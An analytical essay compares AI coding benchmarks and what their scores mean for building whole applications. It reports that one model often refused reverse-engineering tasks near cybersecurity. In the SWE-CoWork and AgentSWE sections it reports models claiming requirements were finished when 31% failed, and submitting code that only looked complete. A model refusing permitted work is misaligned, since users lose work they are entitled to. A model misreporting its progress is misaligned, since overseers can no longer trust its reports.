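By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had resolved 7.0% of the tasks in a run by Vals AI, which placed it third of 66 entries. Copies of leaderboards on other sites list top scores of about 19% resolved and 70% almost resolved in late 2026. These figures are second-hand and may not belong to the same model, so they are only a rough indication.

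Models also now fully resolve a larger share of the tasks they almost resolve. In May, GPT-5.5 almost resolved 27 tasks and fully resolved one of them. Fable 5.1 probably almost resolved 111 and fully resolved 14, or about one in eight. If the second-hand figures are right, the best ratio is now about one in four. Models seem to be getting better at fixing the last few faults in a program.

Early scores reported for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, may partly or wholly reflect the performance of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes pass requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench.

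The benchmark's wording may trigger refusals. Its instructions begin by stating that "this is a reverse-engineering benchmark" and that the model has a compiled binary to work on. Attackers also reverse-engineer software, and Vals AI found that Fable 5.1 often refused tasks close to cybersecurity. On SRE Bench, another Vals AI test, older models helped with 74% of the tasks. Counting those tasks as failures lowers Fable 5.1's score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

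### The programs that defeat every model

Yang and colleagues found that the nine models largely had difficulty with the same tasks. All did better on small utilities, such as nnn (a file manager), fzf (a search tool) and gron (which makes JSON files easier to search). They all did badly on the PHP interpreter, FFmpeg, typst (a typesetting system) and ast-grep (which searches code by structure).

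A large program has more behaviour to discover and more code to write in the same six hours. Its parts also depend on one another. If a model misunderstands how PHP converts text into numbers, for example, the error will produce wrong results in arithmetic, comparisons and sorting. A comparable mistake in gron would affect less of the program.

Yang and colleagues take the agreement between models as a sign that the benchmark measures real differences in difficulty. This is probably right for the extremes, since we would expect FFmpeg to be harder than gron. For programs in the middle, the models might agree for other reasons. They all face the same hidden tests, so a task with unusually strict or obscure tests would look difficult for all of them. They have probably also all seen more code for some kinds of programs than for others.

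Yang and colleagues class 28 of ProgramBench's tasks as easy, so the 14 tasks that Fable 5.1 resolved could all be small programs. A score of 19% would mean 38 resolved tasks, at least 10 of them medium or hard. If that figure holds up, leading models have moved beyond the smallest utilities, though it doesn't show that any of them can rebuild FFmpeg.

AppForge has a similar pattern over a much smaller range. Success falls as apps grow towards 800 lines, but there are too few longer apps to be sure of the trend beyond that. The models produced some good simple apps, such as calculators.

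### Writing everything at once and stopping early

Yang and colleagues also examined how four of the models worked. They sorted each command into categories, such as writing code or trying out the original program, and replayed every file change to see how the code grew.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median commands per task | 868 | 157 | 92 | 17 |
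| Median share of the final code written in one step | 44% | 67% | 53% | 96% or 100% |
| Average changes to existing files per run | 18.3 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Tasks almost resolved | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper gives both figures for GPT-5.4's share.)

GPT-5.4 typically tried the original program a few times, wrote nearly all the code in one step and submitted it. With the notes app, a model working this way might wrongly assume that `restore` puts a note back in the main list and submit its program without comparing it with the original again, though one more command would have revealed the mistake. The Claude models kept returning to the original program as they wrote, so they had more chances to notice such errors.

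How often a model revises its code doesn't predict success very well. Sonnet 4.6 used more than five times as many commands as Opus 4.7 and changed existing files far more often, but it had fewer "almost resolved" tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro revised its code more than Opus 4.7 did and had no "almost resolved" tasks. Checking only helps if the model tries the right cases and understands what went wrong. Four models are too few to separate the effects of working habits from those of general ability.

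Stopping early may be partly due to settings, since GPT-5.4 ran at its defaults and cost only 33 cents per task. It averaged 16 model calls, which is very few for rebuilding a program that took people years to write, so its score of zero probably understates what it could have done.

### MirrorCode and ViBench 2.0

Each model on Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard makes 90 attempts in all, so the second-hand figure of 64% for Claude Fable 5 would correspond to about 58 successes.

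That figure can't be compared directly with the results in Epoch AI's paper. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which should lower scores, but its larger token budget should raise them. The paper also used up to six programming languages for all but the large programs.

The small number of programs adds uncertainty. If a model always succeeded on some of the 15 and always failed on the rest, a score of 64% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points as an estimate of its success on similar programs. The three attempts and two languages make the measurement more precise for these 15 programs, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few.

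On ViBench 2.0, Catasta reports a rise from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family. The benchmark has only 17 products, so if each were built once, a single success would score 6%. A score of 3% therefore suggests that the models built each product at least twice. With two builds each, the number of working builds would have risen from 1 to 18 out of 34. Chance can't plausibly explain that change, even with so few products.

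This is the steepest rise on any of the four benchmarks, partly because a product fails if any one of its test plans fails. Products have 32 plans on average. If those plans failed independently, raising the pass rate for plans from 90% to 98% would raise the share of working products from about 3% to about 52%. Real failures cluster, but a fairly modest reduction in faults can still take a model from almost never delivering a working product to doing so half the time, which is a large improvement for a customer who can't program.

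### Which scores can be compared

Comparisons are safest between models tested on the same version of a benchmark, with the same measure and the same limits. Different versions can share a name. Mercor's ProgramBench leaderboard has 100 tasks, half the original number, and a top score of 4.3%. That score is probably an average over several attempts (13 successes in 300 would fit), because one attempt at each of 100 tasks would give a whole number if the score counted resolved tasks. Vetto's version has 50 tasks and different tests. Neither set of results is directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 7.0%.

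Models can rank differently on the same leaderboard depending on the measure. On AppForge, after the models had seen their compiler errors, Claude Opus 4's average test pass rate was 34.2% and GPT-5's was 29.1%, but GPT-5 finished 19 apps and Opus 4 finished 15. Someone who wanted a first draft to correct by hand might reasonably have preferred Opus 4, while a user who couldn't program would have been better off with GPT-5.

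Comparisons between different benchmarks are much weaker, because a score depends on the tasks being measured. Fable 5 could score 64% on MirrorCode and a later model 7% on ProgramBench even if Fable 5 were not the better model. Both figures count only submissions that pass every test, but MirrorCode shows the model most of its tests and allows a week per attempt.

Models from 2025 finished up to 19% of AppForge's apps, whereas nine mostly newer models resolved nothing in ProgramBench. It's fairly safe to conclude that passing every ProgramBench test was harder than finishing an AppForge app, though the size of the gap isn't informative. The difference could be because ProgramBench's programs are harder to write or because it has so many tests, and the scores aren't enough to tell which.

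The sharpest contrast is with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of short problems. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of them, averaging under ten minutes and $1.29 per problem. That score by itself would badly mislead a buyer about whether a model could build software alone.

### Better models, larger budgets or different scaffolds

A new model's score usually also reflects other changes made at the same time, such as a higher reasoning setting or a longer time limit.

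Reasoning effort alone can greatly change a model's score. On AppForge, Ran and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three reasoning settings and kept everything else the same. It finished 2.97% of apps at the low setting, 3.96% at medium and 14.85% at high. GPT-5 was the best model in the study, but at the low setting it would have been among the weaker ones. A fivefold difference between two models' scores could therefore come entirely from the setting.

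The effect of a scaffold varies more. Claude Opus 4 finished 11.88% of the apps on AppForge both with and without mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold that ProgramBench also uses, and fewer of its apps compiled with the scaffold. Ran and colleagues say that agents bring slight improvements, but that isn't true of this model.

Scaffolds had a much clearer effect in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which compared OpenAI's Codex tool with a plain command-line scaffold.

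| Model, at extra-high reasoning | Plain scaffold | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The full model leads the smallest one by 13 points with the plain scaffold, but by under 3 points with Codex. The smallest model with Codex also scores higher than the full model with the plain scaffold. These tasks are changes to existing code, so the effect on whole programs could be different. Still, a company that tested its new model with Codex and an older one with the plain scaffold could report a large improvement that had little to do with the new model.

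ProgramBench gives the best evidence that the models themselves have improved, because the scaffold stayed the same between the original experiment and GPT-5.5's first success. GPT-5.5 did use more reasoning than the original nine models, but Lieret reports that it also clearly beat Claude Opus 4.7 on every measure when both ran at the extra-high reasoning setting. The comparison is imperfect because that setting may mean different amounts of work at the two companies, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-5.5 led only because its rival was on a default setting.

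The ProgramGym experiments suggest that scaffolds mostly recover partial results. If so, scaffolds are unlikely to explain the rise from no resolved tasks to 14 or more. Better models, given more time to reason, are the more likely cause. Memorised code could also have contributed, since newer models have usually trained on newer data.

The effects of larger budgets and better models are hard to separate completely, because a better model gets more out of a large budget. GPT-5.4 stopped early, so a week would not have helped it, but a model that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes could use all of that time. Evaluators could learn a good deal about the two effects by rerunning an older model at its highest reasoning setting, under the same limits, whenever they test a new one. AppForge would be a good place to start, since its scripts cost almost nothing to rerun and GPT-5's results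 at three settings are already available.

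## What software that passes the tests can still lack

A program that passes every test has given the right results in the situations the tests cover. It may still be slow, break under careless use or be hard to extend with new features. Most application-development benchmarks measure little of this, so some of the best evidence comes from studies of changes to existing code, where researchers have examined quality more closely.

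### Apps that crash

Ran and colleagues say that more than half of the AppForge apps that passed every test also crashed when fuzzed.

The crash rates that Ran and colleagues cite cover all the apps that compiled, not just those that passed every test. GPT-5's rate on first attempts was 52.17%, which is 24 of the 46 apps that compiled. Only 15 of its apps passed every test, and no whole number out of 15 gives that percentage. Ran and colleagues may have counted crashes among the apps that passed separately, but the published totals don't include that count.

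After GPT-5 repaired its compiler errors, 26 of its 83 compiled apps crashed, and the paper's breakdown lists 25 that failed to start. An app that won't open can hardly pass its tests, so if these figures are right, very few of the 19 apps that GPT-5 finished can have crashed. It is safer to say that models from 2025 often wrote apps that crash, since the crash rate among compiled apps after repairs ranged from 27% to 95% across models.

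According to Ran and colleagues, all the crashes were native crashes, which happen in lower-level code beneath the app's Java. They blame invalid values that the apps passed to outside libraries or to Android itself. The models' code was often careful. In one app, GPT-5's code tried to open an Android settings page, tried another if that failed, and displayed a message if both failed. A notes app written this way might handle all its own errors and still crash when a user attached a photo, because it passed an impossible size to Android's image code.

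### Speed, security and upkeep

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a ProgramBench submission could pass even if it were orders of magnitude slower than the original. This is a realistic worry because models often replaced a fast compiled language with Python, which is usually much slower at heavy computation. A Python copy of the file compressor zstd could produce perfect output but be too slow to be useful to a company that compresses terabytes every night.

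In RAL-Bench, Pan and colleagues measure speed and four other qualities of each submission and score them against the same measurements of the original project. The table shows what an exact copy of the original would score under their formulas, next to the average for the 11 models they class as standard. Five "thinking" models did slightly worse.

| Quality | What the evaluators measure | Exact copy | Average model |
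|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of upkeep | An index of how simple the code is | 50% | 33% |
| Security | Serious warnings from an automatic code scanner | 100% | 87% |
| Robustness | Tests with invalid or extreme input | 100% | 71% |
| Speed | Running time | 100% | 34% |
| Resource use | Memory and processor load | 100% | 31% |

An exact copy of the original gets only 50% for upkeep, because the score is r/(1 + r), where r is the submission's index divided by the original's. Upkeep also has the largest weight in the combined score, at 36%, followed by security at 24%, robustness at 16%, and speed and resource use at 12% each. An exact copy would therefore score 82% overall, 30 points more than the average model's 52%.

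Some of these measures are hard to interpret when a program doesn't work. A scanner can't find security holes in features the model never wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, tied for the highest security score (97%) but passed only 30% of the functional tests. A submission also gets zero for speed if it fails the speed tests, so the 34% average combines slow programs with broken ones.

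The extra measures can still show differences between methods that a pass rate misses. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a plan before its code, its functional score barely changed, from 41.8% to 41.2%, but its speed score fell from 43% to 14%. The drop could mean that the programs ran slower or that they failed the speed tests.

Pan and colleagues also planted two faults in each of the 38 projects, and the functional tests caught all 76. This is a small version of mutation testing, which few benchmarks report. But the average project has only 11 functional tests, and one of the originals has 109,500 lines of code, so the planted faults were probably fairly obvious.

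### Short programs in few files

Yang and colleagues took the ProgramBench submissions that passed at least 75% of their tests and compared their code with that of the original programs. The median submission had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The models also wrote far fewer functions. Claude Opus 4.7's submissions had a median of 39, against 133 in the originals, and GPT-5.4's had 9, against 88.

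Some of the code is missing because the submissions do less than the originals, since a submission could fail a quarter of its tests and still count here. The originals may also contain code that the tests never run, such as support for other operating systems. And a Python program usually needs fewer lines than the same program in C. But the difference is probably also partly due to more economical code, because a programmer who can run the finished product on the first day has no reason to reproduce years of abandoned options and workarounds.

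The small number of files doesn't affect people who only run the program. Someone editing it can manage 1,173 lines in three files, and many programmers would prefer that to 15 files of about 80 lines each. In a program the size of FFmpeg, putting the code in so few files would be a serious fault. SQLite, a database that is also one of ProgramBench's tasks, is written as more than a hundred separate files, which its developers combine into one for distribution because a single file is convenient to compile.

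Long functions are a better reason for concern. Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions averaged 42 lines, compared with 26 in the originals. A long function often does several jobs, so a programmer has to understand all of them to change one. Even so, measuring function length is a less reliable way to find out whether a program is hard to change than trying to change it.

### Adding features to the model's own code

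*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has models extend their own programs repeatedly. It contains 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, and 196 stages in total. In one problem, the model first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At the second stage, the tool must also search JavaScript and C++. Later stages add searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections and three more languages. A model that built assumptions about Python into every part of the tool would have to rewrite much of it at the second stage.

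The specifications describe only outward behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It starts each stage with the code it left behind, but without its earlier conversation.

A stage counts as solved only if the program passes the new tests and all the tests from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of stages. No model solved every stage of any problem. An early mistake can cause every later stage to fail, so Orlanski and colleagues also count stages where the program passes the new tests, even if it fails earlier ones. On that measure, GPT-5.5 scored 28.1%.

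The researchers track two signs of decay in the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses a standard measure called cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate routes through a function and rises with every condition or loop:

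- mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = total mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ total mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and two functions with a complexity of 3 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 120, 15 and 15, so the erosion is 120/150, or 80%. This figure will rise if the model adds the next feature to the large function, and fall if it writes a small new function instead.

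| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 human-written Python projects | 34% | 19% |
| All agents, across stages | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, also told which bad habits to avoid | 21% | 21% |

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pieces of code, although one shared function could have handled them all.

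The last row of the table is evidence that users can get better code by asking for it. A list of habits to avoid brought GPT-5.5's erosion below the human average and its verbosity close to it. Even with the list, though, most models' code still got worse from one stage to the next. GPT-5.5 also solved fewer stages with the list, 18 instead of 29. Part of that drop may be chance, since GPT-5.3 Codex solved the same number either way.

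It is less clear how much the decay matters. The share of stages that passed the tests of their core features fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Bad code may have made later work harder, or the later stages may have been harder anyway. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by giving an agent a clean, human-written version of the program halfway through and seeing whether it did better from there.

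Dex Horthy, whose company HumanLayer is built on the idea that coding agents need people involved, thinks the decay is real and serious. *Dex Horthy*, a September 2026 profile from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes a failed experiment at HumanLayer in which unattended agents damaged a healthy codebase. This is one experience from someone with a commercial interest, but it involves a real codebase, whereas SlopCodeBench uses invented problems.

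Lin's Multi-step SWE has longer steps, and its best solve rate is 18.5%. If that figure counts only tasks in which every step succeeded, the model may still do quite well on single steps. A model with an 84% chance of completing each step would finish a series of ten about 17% of the time. A customer could be satisfied with such a model for weeks before a new feature broke the product.

### Finding out what to build

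In all of these tests, someone has already written down what the software should do. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) instead places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gives it 101 assignments, each an addition to a different real project. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to gather the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records, some of which contradict each other.

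*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article about the benchmark, describes a typical assignment. The agent has eight hours and a note of about 200 words. Six colleagues hold the important requirements, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files.

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
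| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Lei and colleagues tested whether agents left assignments unfinished because they didn't know what to build. When two models were given all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra's test pass rate rose to nearly 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight. Better questions would therefore have produced more working features but no more finished assignments. ViBench 2.0 has a similar but much smaller gap between results for test plans and for whole products.

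The researchers found that Claude Opus 5.5 lost requirements at every stage of its runs. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. It also failed to implement some of the requirements it had obtained. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the model knew about.

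For a customer, the worst finding may be that the model's reports were unreliable. Of the 826 requirements Opus 5.5 reported as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in models building AI agents for a customer's needs. Some submissions contained code that looked complete but did little when it ran, and some came with unsupported claims of completion.

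The simulated colleagues are a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and real colleagues might behave differently. They might mention an important requirement without being asked, or notice that the newcomer had gone quiet. They might also be slower and vaguer.

The newest models may also be better at this kind of work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues. An agent succeeds on a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The tasks are office work rather than programming, but they also require keeping track of many obligations at once. Fable 5.2 doesn't appear among SWE-CoWork's published leaders, so that benchmark's figure of 8 of 101 may already be out of date.

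### Whether people would accept the work

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know which were written by models and which by humans.

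The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection doesn't show that a solution is bad. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The 68% comes from only 47 reviews, and METR doesn't include that uncertainty in its results. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the adjusted rejection rate would be closer to 40% than 50%, so the gap is too large for disagreement between reviewers to explain.

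Some of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In others, the tests had missed an ordinary fault, and the solution broke something else in the project or didn't fix the problem. METR also looked for good solutions that the tests had wrongly failed, and found one in a sample of 27 problems. OpenAI found overly strict tests to be much more common, but it had chosen problems that its model kept failing.

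The study is a limited guide to whole applications. The human-written changes averaged about 17 lines, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the current leaders. METR's earlier study used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and its reviewers were METR's own staff.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around maintainers' standards (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and listed what they would require before accepting a change. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that misses any of them scores zero. The rest, such as readability, add to the score. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

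In one task, the model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the others directly. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each warning would be saved. The maintainer made this a blocker, and Opus 4.8 consistently failed it.

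Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench similarly counts "tasteful" solves, which pass the tests and also meet a standard of quality. Its three leading models tied but often succeeded on different tasks, so a model that writes good code for one task may write poor code for another.

METR points out that its study gave models one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Two benchmarks built from recorded coding sessions use a simulated user who comments on the work, which gives some idea of how much revision would help. In *SWE-Together* (2026), stronger agents needed fewer corrections from the user. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), feedback presumably helped, but Claude Opus 5.5 still met only 65.3% of users' goals after an average of 6.4 messages.

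A second round of requirements can also change which model looks best. *SWE-WhatIf* compared several rankings with Agent Arena, which ranks models by real users' sessions. On a scale where 1 means the same order, its own ranking scored 0.80 for agreement with Agent Arena, and a ranking from a benchmark with no user scored 0.53. Claude models did relatively well when users added requirements later, while GPT models were more efficient when the user stated everything at the start. Most application-development benchmarks state everything at the start, so they may slightly favour GPT models.

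Many customers will never read the code, so a maintainer's standards may not matter to them. Someone who wants a habit tracker for personal use needs it to work and may never change it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to judging work as these customers would. It gives agents real freelance projects of many kinds, including some outside software, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

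That is a large rise in 13 months, and it suggests that models are getting better at producing work people would accept, as well as at passing tests. It is also a reason to give less weight to METR's results for models from 2024 and 2025. But most of the work still falls short of a professional's, and the index covers each project only as delivered. Code quality matters to a start-up that plans to develop its product for years, even if nobody there can read the code, because an agent working on tangled code may cost more for each new feature and break old ones.

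### What better tests could catch

Many of these faults go undetected only because nobody has written a test for them. The table shows which part of each problem an automatic check could handle and which part needs a person.

| Fault | Possible automatic check | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The app crashes on unusual input | Fuzz every finished program and count a crash as a failure | Very little |
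| The program is far slower than the original | Set a time limit as a multiple of the original's time | How slow is too slow |
| A new feature breaks an old one | Rerun all earlier tests after each change | Which old behaviour should change |
| The agent forgets a requirement | Write a hidden test for each one | What the requirement is when colleagues disagree |
| The code is hard to extend | Have the same agent add a feature to each submission, and compare the costs | Which features are likely to come next |
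| The design doesn't suit the project | Style checkers catch a small part | Nearly everything else |

The first three checks would take little work to add to benchmarks that have a reference program. AppForge already fuzzes its apps, but a crash doesn't affect whether an app counts as successful. ProgramBench could record how long the original program takes on each test and fail a submission that takes, say, 50 times as long.

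Checking whether code is hard to extend would take more resources, but it would avoid arguments about style. If an agent could add the next three features to a 1,000-line file as easily as to 15 tidy files, the choice between them would be a matter of taste. Ease of extension may become the more useful standard if agents do most of the maintenance. METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code.

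Even the fault in the warning function is testable once someone has thought of it. A test could redirect the function's output to a file and check that every line arrives. The difficult part was foreseeing that a later programmer might redirect the output, and the maintainer foresaw it because of long experience with the project. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task turning such experience into criteria, or over 6,000 hours in total.
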